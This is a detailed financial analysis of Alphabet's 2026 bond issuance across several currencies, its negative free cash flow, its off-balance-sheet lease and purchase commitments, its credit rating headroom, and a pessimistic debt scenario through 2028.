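If Alphabet raised another $45 billion from dollar bonds and no other outside money, it could spend about $223 billion without drawing on its savings. That is only 9% to 14% more than it planned to spend in 2026, but its spending grew by 74% in 2025 and will more than double in 2026. Two sales of the current size will probably not be enough on their own.

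If capital expenditure reached $300 billion, each dollar sale would have to raise $41 billion to close the gap, even with $40 billion from bonds in other currencies. That is more than the $37 billion Amazon sold in March. Alphabet could use its savings instead, and its operating cash flow may grow faster than 13% if customers pay for the AI chips it has been building. But investors who expect each of the twice-yearly sales to raise $25 billion may be underestimating their size.

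### How to tell in 2027

The first evidence of whether Alphabet was following the plan came in November 2026. A year earlier, it had sold dollar and euro bonds at the same time (Alphabet filing, 2025). This time it sold euro bonds shortly after its quarterly results, then its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales*, 2026). There is no report of a third US dollar sale. That fits the plan, although a company that had borrowed $25 billion in August might not have sold more dollar bonds in November anyway.

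If Alphabet keeps to its 2026 schedule, it will next sell dollar bonds in February 2027, soon after it gives more detail on that year's spending, and again in August. A third public sale of dollar bonds within the year would break the plan as most naturally read. That would hurt lenders' trust less if Alphabet had first announced an acquisition to pay for. If the sale came without warning and the money went on data centers, lenders would have little reason to believe the next timetable. Holding only one sale in a year would also depart from the plan, but few bondholders would complain.

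Alphabet could follow the wording of the plan but defeat its purpose by holding two sales of $50 billion each. It could also have developers sell dollar bonds between those sales, backed by Alphabet's leases. Lenders can check for this by adding up all new dollar debt that depends on Alphabet, whoever issues it.

Spreads will be another test of whether investors believe the timetable. If they do, Alphabet's spreads should widen less than Amazon's on rumors of new sales in the spring and autumn, and more of any widening should come in the weeks before February and August. One year would provide only two sales to judge by, and a change in the market's view of AI could easily hide the effect.

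## August to December 2026: more bonds and a wider cash shortfall

In the four months after the August sale, Alphabet sold bonds in four more currencies or markets abroad and reported another quarter of negative free cash flow. Its shares had their worst day in more than 20 years, and the August bonds probably lost value over the same period.

### After the August sale

Press reports don't give later prices or spreads for the ten August bonds, but *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026) gives the price of a similar Alphabet bond, denominated in dollars and due in 2031, with a 4.1% coupon. The five-year notes Alphabet sold in February have the same coupon. On November 2 the 2031 bond traded at about 95.43 cents on the dollar, which works out to a yield of about 5.3%.

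The five-year notes sold in August have a coupon of 4.875%. At a yield of 5.3%, they would have been worth about $982 for each $1,000 of face value. That is a loss of just under 2% in three months, during which buyers earned about 1.2% in interest. The 40-year notes lost about 6% if their yield rose by the same amount.

It is unclear from the price how much of this came from Treasury yields and how much from a wider spread. By early November, however, spreads on some of Alphabet's existing euro bonds were as much as 0.6 percentage points wider than when those bonds began trading, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (*Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家*, 2026).

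By September, investors were treating AI companies' bonds differently from those of other companies. In BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026), a Reuters story, Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, said that bonds to pay for acquisitions by drug companies and insurers had sold with little or no concession. Portfolio managers told Reuters that they didn't expect the hyperscalers to default, but they objected to how much the companies were borrowing and how hard the borrowing was to predict. Six weeks earlier, Alphabet's banks had described a timetable for its dollar sales.

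Investors were concerned about the borrowers' future income as well as the supply of bonds, even if nobody expected a default soon. Colby Stilson of the investment firm Brown Advisory said he was being selective partly "because of the lack of visibility into that return on invested capital."

The same story cites a research note in which the bank BNY said Alphabet had to offer a large concession to complete the August sale. That describes the opening offer better than the final terms, because the final concession on the 40-year notes was at most about 15 basis points. BNY may also have been comparing Alphabet with companies that paid no concession.

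### Australian dollars

Alphabet sold A$5.5 billion of bonds, worth about $3.9 billion, on August 19, thirteen days after the dollar sale. Investors paid for them on August 27. Orders exceeded A$18 billion, more than three times the amount on sale, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet Raises $3.9B in First Australian Bond Sale as AI Spending Surges* (2026). Alphabet was the first hyperscaler building AI on this scale to borrow in the Australian bond market. It was also the first large US technology company since Apple in 2016 to sell a "Kangaroo" bond, the name for a bond that a foreign company sells in Australia.

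The coupons were higher than on the dollar bonds, as the amounts and terms in Cleary Gottlieb's notice make clear.

| Due | Amount | Coupon | Coupon on dollar notes of the same length, August 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | A$500 million | 5.20% | 4.625% |
| 2029 | A$750 million | floating | floating |
| 2031 | A$750 million | 5.50% | 4.875% |
| 2031 | A$1.5 billion | floating | none sold |
| 2036 | A$1 billion | 6.25% | 5.450% |
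| 2046 | A$1 billion | 6.90% | 6.250% |

Alphabet probably went to Australia to reach lenders who hadn't yet bought much of its debt, since a company looking for low coupons would not have borrowed there. The higher coupons don't mean that Australian investors trusted Alphabet less, because interest rates differ between the two currencies.

Floating-rate notes made up 41% of the sale, compared with 5% of the August dollar sale. This left Alphabet more exposed to Australian interest rates, unless it used derivatives to fix its payments. Even so, a rise of one percentage point would cost it only A$22.5 million a year.

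### Profit rose and cash fell

Alphabet reported its third-quarter results on October 28. Revenue was $127.6 billion, up 25% from a year earlier, and Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion. Operating income rose 30% to $40.6 billion. But cash from operations fell 13% to $42.3 billion, while capital expenditure more than doubled to $51.4 billion.

Free cash flow was therefore minus $9.1 billion, after minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter. Operating cash fell despite higher operating income because working capital rose. Working capital is the money tied up in a business's daily operations, such as in unsold goods and unpaid customer bills.

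Suppose Alphabet spends $100 million in September on AI chips that it will sell to a customer for $150 million. Its cash falls by $100 million, but its profit doesn't change, because accountants count the unsold chips as an asset. It delivers the chips in January and records a profit of $50 million, but the customer has two months to pay, so the $150 million doesn't arrive until March. A company that is rapidly increasing such sales can report higher profits each quarter and still run short of cash.

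The table separates working capital from the rest of operating cash flow, in billions of dollars. It uses figures that Rijo compiled from Alphabet's results.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations before working capital | 44.6 | 59.7 |
| Change in working capital | +3.8 | −17.4 |
| Cash from operations | 48.4 | 42.3 |
| Capital expenditure | 24.0 | 51.4 |
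| Free cash flow | 24.5 | −9.1 |

Excluding changes in working capital, operating cash flow rose by 34%, slightly faster than operating income. It would have exceeded capital expenditure by about $8 billion.

Rising inventory explains only part of the cash shortfall. Inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion on September 30. Alphabet didn't explain the increase, but the obvious reason is that it was preparing chips for sale, since it said that sales of systems built on its TPU chips had contributed meaningfully to revenue growth. In the third quarter, inventory used $3.2 billion of cash. Without that, free cash flow would still have been minus $5.8 billion.

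Other items used more cash. Customers owed Alphabet $3.9 billion more than at the start of the quarter, income taxes used $3.7 billion, and a catch-all category called other assets used $7.8 billion. Accrued expenses (costs a company has recorded but not yet paid) reduced cash by $1.2 billion, after adding $8.1 billion in the comparable period of 2025. That change accounts for more than two-fifths of the $21.2 billion swing in working capital.

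Alphabet won't recover the taxes, but it should get back more than it spent on the chips when customers pay for them. If chip sales keep growing, though, it will have to build the next batch before it is paid for the last one, which could reduce its cash for years.

### How Alphabet covered the gap

Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares during the quarter and bought back no stock. The August dollar bonds and the Australian bonds, less fees and discounts, account for essentially all of the $28.7 billion.

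The share sales probably came from the $40 billion program that Alphabet set up in June, mainly to raise cash for payments connected with employees' stock awards. Those payments averaged about $6 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. If they continued at that pace, the company sold about twice as much stock as it needed to cover them and could spend the rest on anything, including data centers.

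Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from the notes and shares, about four and a half times its shortfall in free cash flow. It also had to repay a $2 billion note and pay a little under $3 billion in dividends. Most of the money was therefore available for acquisitions, stakes in other companies or its cash reserve.

In Gerut (2026), *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, the independent analyst Luke Lango says Alphabet is paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash." This is an exaggeration, since cash from operations equaled 82% of capital expenditure in the quarter, and Alphabet raised more than twice as much from lenders as from new shareholders. The cloud results support Lango's broader point that Alphabet had trouble paying for its expansion rather than finding customers.

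### The worst day in two decades

Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 13% on October 29, cutting its market value from $3.97 trillion to $3.46 trillion. The Associated Press called it the company's worst trading day in more than 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). The shares lost almost 19% in October, so the month's decline wasn't only a reaction to the results.

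Analysts disagreed about the cause. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, wrote that the cloud business had performed as it should and "the problem is everything else." Google Search revenue grew by 12%, down from 17% in the second quarter and below the 15% analysts had expected. Wagner described a fear that AI would take business away from search. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives thought the cloud results mattered more than the weaker search figure.

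Kitson attributes the slow growth in search to falling traffic caused by AI summaries, but Alphabet said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, mainly blamed exchange rates. He also said the company was earning less from AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature, which gives some support to Wagner's worry. People may search more often while each search brings in less money.

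Alphabet's advertising business could matter more to lenders than one quarter's working capital. Advertising brought in $82 billion, nearly two-thirds of the company's revenue, and it needs far less new equipment than the cloud business to keep growing.

Net income also fell, from $35.0 billion to $26.5 billion, but an $8.7 billion loss on Alphabet's stakes in other companies more than accounts for the drop. Lango linked the loss to SpaceX and called it "accounting noise." The term seems to apply equally to the second quarter's much larger gains.

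The cost of insuring Alphabet's debt with five-year credit default swaps rose on the same day by as much as 5.3 basis points to 84, its largest rise since September 21, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*Alphabet财报令人失望，AI举债投入回报担忧加剧*, 2026).

Over five years, a rise of 5.3 basis points adds up to only about a quarter of 1% of the insured debt. The shares fell 13% on the same results. The difference is reasonable, because slower growth can wipe out much of a share's value long before the company has trouble paying its lenders.

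Still, 84 basis points is a high premium for a borrower this strong. If lenders lost 60 cents on the dollar in a default, the premium would cover a 1.4% chance of default each year, or nearly 7% over five years. Few investors can have thought default was that likely. Part of the premium pays sellers for bearing the risk, and part probably reflects a rush to buy protection. Trading in swaps on the ten largest hyperscalers and chipmakers had grown more than eightfold in 2026, to $176 billion, according to Jigar Patel, a credit strategist at Barclays.

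The premium was also well above the spread of about 50 basis points on the five-year notes Alphabet sold in August. Unless that spread had widened too, an investor willing to take Alphabet's credit risk could earn more by selling swaps than by buying the notes.

### What Alphabet still planned to spend

Alphabet kept its forecast of $195 billion to $205 billion in capital expenditure for 2026. It had spent $132 billion by the end of September, which left $63 billion to $73 billion for the fourth quarter. The low end would require spending 23% more than in the third quarter, and the high end 42% more. Capital expenditure rose by 28%, 26% and 14% in the first three quarters, so the low end looks achievable.

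The size of the next shortfall depends on operating cash. If operations bring in $42.3 billion again, free cash flow will be about minus $21 billion to minus $31 billion. If they bring in $52.4 billion, as they did in the last quarter of 2025, it will be about minus $11 billion to minus $21 billion. Both ranges are worse than the third quarter's result.

Free cash flow over the twelve months to September was $19.7 billion, but it was positive only because the last quarter of 2025 contributed about $24.6 billion. Once that quarter drops out of the total, the twelve-month figure will almost certainly be negative.

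Alphabet has said only that its capital expenditure will rise significantly in 2027. Gerut writes that spending is expected to reach $300 billion that year. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, gave no such figure, but it could easily be mistaken for the company's guidance because it comes right after Gerut's report that Alphabet had confirmed its 2026 forecast.

The number is still plausible. If Alphabet meets its plan for the fourth quarter and then holds spending at that pace, it will spend $252 billion to $292 billion in 2027. An increase during the year could easily take the total past $300 billion.

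Other hyperscalers may be competing for the same lenders. Goldman Sachs forecast that the group would sell $420 billion of bonds in 2027, 60% more than the estimate for 2026, according to data Reuters cited in September. The forecast doesn't subtract repayments, so the companies' debt would grow by somewhat less.

### Euros, then Hong Kong and Singapore dollars

On Monday, November 2, two trading days after the fall in its shares, Alphabet sold €6 billion of bonds, worth about $6.7 billion. The bonds came in seven parts, one of them floating-rate, maturing in two to 19 years. Barclays, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank managed the sale.

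Investors ordered more than €17.1 billion of bonds, or about €2.90 for each euro on sale, compared with about €2 in May. But Alphabet was selling a third less debt than in May and paying more for it, so the higher ratio may not mean that demand had recovered. Shortly before the sale closed, a person familiar with it expected every part to have a wider spread than in May.

Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for latest AI megabond deal* (2026) gives a concession of 8.8 basis points for May, but no figure is available for November. The drop in the price of Alphabet's older euro bonds probably raised the company's costs much more than any concession did. Even if every new bond had a spread 0.6 percentage points wider than in May, the extra interest would be €36 million a year.

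Alphabet's longest bond in November also had a much shorter maturity than the longest it had sold before. Its longest euro bond from May is due in 2063, 37 years after the sale. Most of the demand in November was for the 19-year bonds, so investors were still willing to lend for a long time at the right price. Alphabet may have been unwilling to pay the spread they would have wanted for 30 or 40 years.

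Later in the week of the euro sale, AI-related assets fell widely after the US midterm results raised fears of closer scrutiny of data center construction. News of management changes at Nvidia also unsettled investors, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)首次发行港元及新加坡元债券 筹资近40亿美元拓宽AI融资渠道* (2026). Alphabet nevertheless sold its first Hong Kong dollar and Singapore dollar bonds on November 12. It raised HK$16 billion and S$2.28 billion, nearly $4 billion in total. It had been considering raising at least HK$8 billion and S$1.5 billion.

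The early order books were weaker than they looked. Banks arranging the sale had placed HK$12.78 billion of the first HK$24 billion of orders, more than half, and S$790 million of the first S$2.5 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026), another Reuters story. A bank that buys bonds for itself does lend Alphabet money, but it also earns fees from the sale, so its order is poor evidence of what other investors think.

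Demand grew during the day, and the banks cut the opening yields by 20 to 30 basis points.

| Currency | Length | Opening yield | Final yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong dollar | 2 years | 4.60% | 4.35% |
| Hong Kong dollar | 5 years | 5.00% | 4.70% |
| Hong Kong dollar | 10 years | 5.50% | 5.20% |
| Singapore dollar | 2 years | 2.75% | 2.50% |
| Singapore dollar | 5 years | 3.25% | 3.00% |
| Singapore dollar | 10 years | 3.65% | 3.40% |
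| Singapore dollar | 30 years | 4.00% | 3.80% |

When the banks announced the final guidance, investors had ordered more than HK$32.5 billion and S$4 billion of bonds, or about 2.0 and 1.8 times the amounts on sale. The ratio for the August dollar sale was much higher, at 4.6, but it was based on peak orders.

The Hong Kong yields are more informative than most foreign ones because Hong Kong keeps its currency within a narrow band against the US dollar. Alphabet paid 4.70% for five years there, while its dollar bond due in 2031 had yielded about 5.3% ten days earlier. Part of that difference may come from lower interest rates in Hong Kong, and hedging would cancel that part, but some of it could be a real saving. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, pointed out that bonds in Asian currencies face less competition than those in US dollars and that local investors rarely get to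 lend to such a highly rated global technology company.

The two November sales together raised about $10.5 billion. That is roughly enough to cover the smallest of the likely fourth-quarter shortfalls, or about a third of the largest. The sales also brought Alphabet's foreign-currency bond sales in 2026 to about $46 billion, slightly more than the $45 billion it had raised in US dollars.

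## Whether Alphabet can carry the debt

On November 20 Alphabet sold another C$6 billion (US$4.19 billion) of bonds in four parts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). That brought its long-term debt to an estimated $143 billion or so at face value, which is June's total plus later sales, minus the note that fell due in August. Long-term debt rose by about 479% in the year to September, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). The percentage is high mainly because Alphabet had owed so little before.

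Alphabet could pay its lenders all their interest and principal on time and still waste its shareholders' money if the data centers don't earn more than they cost, so evidence that the debt is safe doesn't show that the spending is wise.

### Ratings, interest and reserves

S&P rates Alphabet AA+, one step below its top grade, with a stable outlook, according to *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*, an article about the agency's research. S&P could downgrade Alphabet if its net debt (debt minus cash) exceeds one year's EBITDA (profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). In April 2025, Alphabet could have added more than $200 billion of net debt before reaching that limit, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Alphabet Inc.'s Proposed Senior Unsecured Notes Rated 'AA+'* (2025).

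Alphabet has borrowed a great deal since then, but Nangle (2026), in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*, writes that it still stands out among the six largest hyperscalers for how much room it has before a downgrade. S&P Global Ratings has also allowed for several years of weak cash flow. In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), it forecasts negative free cash flow for all six companies in 2026 and 2027 and no recovery until 2029.

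The rating rests on a large assumption that the spending on AI will work out. S&P has to assume this, Nangle points out, because the hyperscalers don't quantify their returns on AI investment. In its models, revenue generally accelerates in 2028 while capital expenditure grows more slowly. S&P's spending forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. Earlier in 2026 it expected the five largest cloud companies to spend $1 trillion a year by 2029. By August it expected six companies, with SpaceX added, to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027.

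Alphabet's interest expense has been small compared with its operating income so far. In the first half of 2026, operating income was $80.5 billion and interest expense was $1.8 billion, a ratio of 44. That expense excludes $0.6 billion of interest that Alphabet added to the cost of unfinished buildings instead of charging it against profit. Including it lowers the ratio to 33. The ratio for the second quarter alone was 25, perhaps because Alphabet also recorded interest on a $2.1 billion court award to PriceRunner, a price-comparison company.

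The bonds sold since June have raised Alphabet's interest bill. By late November, the coupons on all its bonds came to roughly $6 billion a year, and operating income was running at about 26 times that, or about $160 billion. Operating income could fall by 95% and still cover the interest.

Alphabet also held $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities on June 30, but $80.0 billion of that was SpaceX shares it could not yet sell. The remaining $162.5 billion was mostly cash, government bonds and other debt securities, and exceeded Alphabet's long-term debt by $61 billion. The company has raised and spent large sums since then, so the margin in December may be quite different.

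The SpaceX shares still give lenders some protection. If Alphabet sold them at half their June value, the pre-tax proceeds would pay more than six years of interest at the current rate. But the shares are a poor reserve against a downturn in AI, because SpaceX is also an AI company and its shares could fall just when Alphabet needed the money. Alphabet already recorded a loss on its stakes in other companies in the third quarter.

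Even after its share price fell in October, Alphabet's shares were worth $3.46 trillion, about 24 times its debt. The company could in principle raise enough to repay all of its bonds by issuing about 4% more shares. Existing shareholders would dislike that, but the option protects lenders as long as investors value the company highly.

PIMCO expected capital expenditure to absorb 94% of the hyperscalers' operating cash in 2026, up from less than half two years earlier. It still considered them less indebted than the wider market, according to MetaTrader's *AI Hyperscalers Are Taking on Debt*. Alphabet spent more than that average, with capital expenditure equal to 104% of its operating cash in the first nine months. Its third-quarter free cash flow was minus $9 billion, but that included a one-off payment of $5.2 billion in July for a European antitrust fine and the interest on it. Without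 that payment, free cash flow would have been about minus $4 billion.

### The backlog and the customers behind it

On June 30 Alphabet had a revenue backlog of $519.5 billion, nearly all of it for cloud services. Alphabet expected to record just over half of that as revenue within 24 months, or about $32 billion a quarter. Cloud revenue in the third quarter was $30.7 billion, so the contracts Alphabet had signed by June would keep cloud revenue near its recent level for two years. By September the backlog had grown to $567.7 billion.

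The backlog is good evidence of demand, particularly because Alphabet leaves out contracts that customers can cancel. But a lender can't treat it as a reserve, because Alphabet has to build and run the data centers before it earns the money. A larger backlog therefore also commits Alphabet to more spending. Google Cloud's operating margin was 36% in the third quarter. At that margin, $130 billion of yearly revenue from the backlog would produce about $47 billion of operating income.

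The backlog is also only as reliable as the customers. Alphabet is an investor in Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude and buys computing power from Google. Alphabet's June filing doesn't break the backlog down by customer, so readers can't work out Anthropic's share from it. A contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, is public and accounts for $16.8 billion, or 3% of September's backlog, according to Rijo. The share that depends on AI companies is probably much larger than 3%, since few other customers need computing power on this scale.

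When Alphabet invests in a customer, that customer's orders are weaker evidence of demand. If Alphabet puts $10 billion into an AI developer that then spends it all on Google Cloud, Alphabet records $10 billion of revenue, but it has only got its own money back and has had to pay for the electricity and servers. It comes out ahead only if its stake in the developer turns out to be valuable.

Alphabet's shares in private companies were on its books at $124.3 billion in June. Most of that was a stake in one company that Alphabet doesn't name, probably the AI developer Anthropic. Alphabet had also agreed to provide a private company with $20 billion of further funding by 2030 if that company meets certain targets. If a developer like Anthropic ran into trouble, Alphabet could lose a customer and much of the value of an investment at the same time.

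If AI developers made up 40% of the backlog and all stopped paying, Alphabet would lose about $52 billion of revenue a year. At the cloud division's usual margin, that would cut operating income by $19 billion, but Alphabet would still bear the cost of its servers and buildings, so the drop could approach the full $52 billion. Operating income would then be about $108 billion, more than 17 times the current interest bill. This would hurt shareholders severely, but bondholders could tolerate it.

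### Promises that accountants don't count as debt

Alphabet has promised suppliers and landlords far more than it has borrowed from bondholders. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars, from Alphabet's June filing and Rijo's account of its September filing.

| Promise | June 30 | September 30 | When it takes cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | 707.0 | 924.4 | As suppliers deliver, mostly by 2030 |
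| Leases that haven't started | 85.2 | 130.5 | From the start of each lease |
| Backstops and guarantees | 51.4 | 98.5 | Only if another company fails to pay |

Rijo also reports a broader total of $1.08 trillion for September. That seems to correspond to $811 billion in June, so comparing it with the $707 billion exaggerates the increase. On the narrower measure, purchase commitments grew by 31% in three months.

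These commitments partly overlap with capital expenditure. Most are long-term agreements for equipment and components for Alphabet's data centers, so much of the money will appear as capital expenditure when Alphabet pays it. Some of the components will go into chips that Alphabet sells to customers.

These commitments make it harder for Alphabet to improve its cash flow by building less. If, for example, it had promised a supplier $10 billion a year for memory chips until 2030 and demand for AI fell in 2028, it would still have to take the chips, resell them or pay to get out of the contract. If 90% of September's commitments fall due by the end of 2030, those payments will average about $196 billion a year, roughly Alphabet's entire capital budget for 2026. Some of its energy contracts last even longer, and Alphabet generally has to pay for a minimum amount of power whether it uses it or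 not.

Leases are closer to ordinary debt. The $130.5 billion is the total rent Alphabet will owe on leases that begin over the next several years. If they last 15 years on average, the rent will eventually come to about $8.7 billion a year, more than the current interest on all of its bonds. Alphabet records a liability only when a lease starts, so the $20.6 billion of lease liabilities on its June balance sheet doesn't include these leases.

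The backstops are harder to value. Suppose a developer builds a data center and rents it to an AI company for $500 million a year over 15 years. Banks may doubt the AI company will survive that long, so Alphabet promises to cover the rent if it doesn't. If the tenant fails after five years, Alphabet could owe $500 million a year for the next ten. But Alphabet can use the building or find another tenant, and under some conditions it can pay a fee to end the obligation.

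Alphabet was short of computing capacity in 2026, so it might have welcomed taking over a finished data center. In a slump, doing so would be much more expensive, because tenants would be failing just as demand for space was falling. Alphabet's estimate of the cost was small but rising. In June 2026 it valued its data center backstops as an $815 million liability, just under 2% of the $43.8 billion it could have to pay. At the end of 2025, the liability was 0.4% of a maximum of $16.9 billion.

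Rating agencies disagree about how much weight to give such promises. *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026) argues that the reported amounts depend on accounting rules that require a lot of judgment about the future. That could matter in cases like Meta's data center in El Paso, where the first leases last only four years but Meta may owe a large payment if it leaves.

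Moody's warned that companies relying on off-balance-sheet leases risk a "material" deterioration in their credit, while S&P took a different view, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). KBRA, a smaller rating agency, also sees these commitments as an increasingly important part of credit risk in *AI Credit*, which covers Alphabet and six other companies.

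Under a rough version of S&P's test, Alphabet could have taken on about $230 billion more debt before its net debt equaled one year's EBITDA. In the first half of 2026 its EBITDA was running at about $189 billion a year, and its cash and securities, excluding the SpaceX shares, exceeded its debt and existing lease liabilities by about $41 billion. The unstarted leases and the backstops came to $229 billion in September, so counting both in full would use up almost all of that room.

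That would be too harsh, because rent due in 2040 is worth much less than rent due today and not all the tenants will fail. S&P adds debt-like obligations to its measure of debt but judges guarantees case by case. But the backstops and guarantees nearly doubled in three months, and if they keep growing at that pace, they will matter more to Alphabet's rating than its bond sales do.

### Forty-year bonds and six-year servers

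The complaint that the El Paso bond used long-term debt to pay for short-lived chips could also apply to Alphabet. Of the money Alphabet borrowed in August, 40% falls due in 2046 or later. The company spreads the cost of a server over about six years, so it could replace its servers six times before it repays the 2066 notes.

The comparison leaves out data center land, buildings and related assets, which last much longer than servers and network equipment. In June, servers and network equipment made up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure by cost, and the longer-lived assets made up the rest. The August sale happened to have almost the same split, with $15 billion due within ten years and $10 billion due in 20 years or more.

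If Alphabet spent the $25 billion in these proportions, it would buy $15 billion of servers and $10 billion of buildings. Six years later it would have written off the servers but repaid only $8 billion of the bonds. It would still owe $17 billion, about $7 billion more than the buildings had cost. The objection therefore applies to about 28% of the August debt.

Even for that part, how much the servers earn matters more than the length of the debt. Suppose a company borrows $600 million for 40 years at 6.5% and spends it on servers. If the servers bring in $124 million a year for six years, after running costs, they earn back their price with interest. The company can set the money aside to repay the bond or use it to buy new servers. If they bring in only $80 million a year, they were worth about $387 million when the company bought them, and it has lost $213 million. Borrowing for six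 years instead of 40 would not have increased the servers' earnings, but it would have forced the company to face the loss sooner.

The stronger worry is that long debt makes it easier to put off admitting a mistake. A company with six-year debt has to persuade lenders to refinance it, and they can refuse if the servers it first bought earned too little. Lenders who hold Alphabet's 40-year bonds won't have that choice until the bonds come due.

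For a lender worried about default, though, long maturities are mostly good, because companies often default when a large debt falls due and nobody will refinance it. If all $143 billion of Alphabet's debt were in five-year notes with evenly spread repayment dates, the company would have to repay or refinance about $29 billion every year. In fact, only $2 billion was due in the twelve months after June 30. Alphabet pays more interest for this safety. The three longest August notes have an average coupon of about 6.4%, compared with 4.875% on the five-year notes, a difference of about $150 million a year on $10 billion.

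Alphabet could pay its bondholders from advertising revenue even if every AI server it owned became worthless. That makes it a much safer borrower than a data center developer with one tenant.

### A stress case to 2028

If AI spending keeps rising but earns nothing extra, Alphabet could spend $300 billion on capital expenditure in both 2027 and 2028 while its operations bring in $170 billion a year, about the same as in 2026. After paying $12 billion a year in dividends, it would be short $142 billion a year. Interest on the new debt would raise the average shortfall to about $150 billion a year.

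Suppose also that Alphabet sells no shares, keeps its savings and borrows the whole amount at 6.5%, nearly a percentage point more than it paid on average in August. Debt starts at $143 billion, assuming savings cover any remaining shortfall in 2026. The interest figures are yearly costs based on year-end debt.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | $143 billion | $293 billion | $443 billion |
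| Yearly interest | $6 billion | $16 billion | $26 billion |
| Operating income of $160 billion divided by interest | 26 | 10 | 6 |

The last row overstates how easily Alphabet could cover its interest, because operating income would not stay at $160 billion. New servers and buildings add to depreciation even if they bring in no revenue. If $650 billion of them enter service by the end of 2028, with 60% of the cost spread over six years and the rest over 25, yearly depreciation would rise by about $75 billion. Operating income would then fall to about $85 billion, a little over three times the interest.

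Alphabet could still make its debt payments, because depreciation doesn't use cash and interest would take about a seventh of the cash its operations produced before interest. But it would probably lose its AA+ rating. If it still had the $162.5 billion of reserves it held in June, its net debt would be about $280 billion, even before counting leases and guarantees. That is 1.4 times EBITDA, above the limit of 1.0 in S&P's 2025 report.

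Lenders who had to sell would lose money well before any default. If the spread on the 40-year notes widened by another 0.5 percentage points, their price would fall by nearly 7%.

This scenario is deliberately pessimistic. Operating cash grew by 13% in the first nine months of 2026, and Alphabet would be very unlikely to spend another $300 billion if the first $300 billion had earned nothing. It could also use its savings, which would cover more than half of the new borrowing, or sell shares, as it did in June.

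Stopping in 2029 might be hard, however. After the extra interest, operations would bring in about $150 billion a year. If the purchase commitments still required close to $196 billion of yearly spending, Alphabet would need almost $60 billion a year from other sources to cover that spending and its dividends, until it had fulfilled or renegotiated the contracts. It could keep borrowing for two years after deciding to stop expanding.

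### What shareholders need

A rough calculation shows how much more shareholders need than lenders do. Suppose Alphabet spends $200 billion in a year, $120 billion on servers that last six years and $80 billion on buildings that last 25. To earn 8%, the investment has to bring in about $33 billion a year before depreciation. Depreciation takes $23 billion of that, so operating income has to rise by about $10 billion and stay there. If Alphabet spends the same amount the next year to expand further, operating income has to rise by another $10 billion.

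So far, profit has grown by more than this. Third-quarter operating income rose 30% from a year earlier, though a $3.5 billion fine had reduced the earlier figure. Excluding fines from both quarters, it rose about 20%, or $27 billion at a yearly rate. Google Cloud's operating income rose to $11.12 billion from $3.59 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings* argues that AI investments are already earning returns in both cloud computing and advertising.

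But some of that growth would have come without the new data centers, since advertising was growing before the boom. Much of the cost also hasn't been deducted from profit yet, because Alphabet doesn't depreciate assets until they are in service. On June 30 it had $122.8 billion of assets that weren't yet in service. On the same assumptions about their lifespans, depreciation on them will add about $14 billion a year to its costs, equal to half of the increase in operating income.

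David Russell, global head of market strategy at the brokerage TradeStation, warned in an article carried by Webull that earnings growth "may not be enough to justify investment if capex is depleting cash." This is a weak reason to expect a default, because Alphabet has ample income and reserves, but a stronger reason for shareholders to worry. They gain nothing from higher profits if the company has to spend all the cash on replacing servers to sustain those profits.

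The difference between the two kinds of investor shrinks as the bonds get longer. Someone who lends to Alphabet until 2028 needs little more than the company's existing cash and advertising income, but a lender until 2066 has to care whether the AI spending works, because Alphabet must remain profitable through several generations of technology.

If AI doesn't earn enough to repay long-term lenders, Alphabet would have to rely on its advertising business, which is also at risk. AI could draw people away from search, and courts could weaken Google's position. In the US case over its advertising technology, the Justice Department has asked for structural remedies, which could force Google to sell parts of the business. Alphabet warned in its June filing that such remedies could materially harm it. The 40-year notes pay a fixed 6.5%, so their buyers bear some of the risk of a long decline but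 get no share of the profits if AI succeeds.
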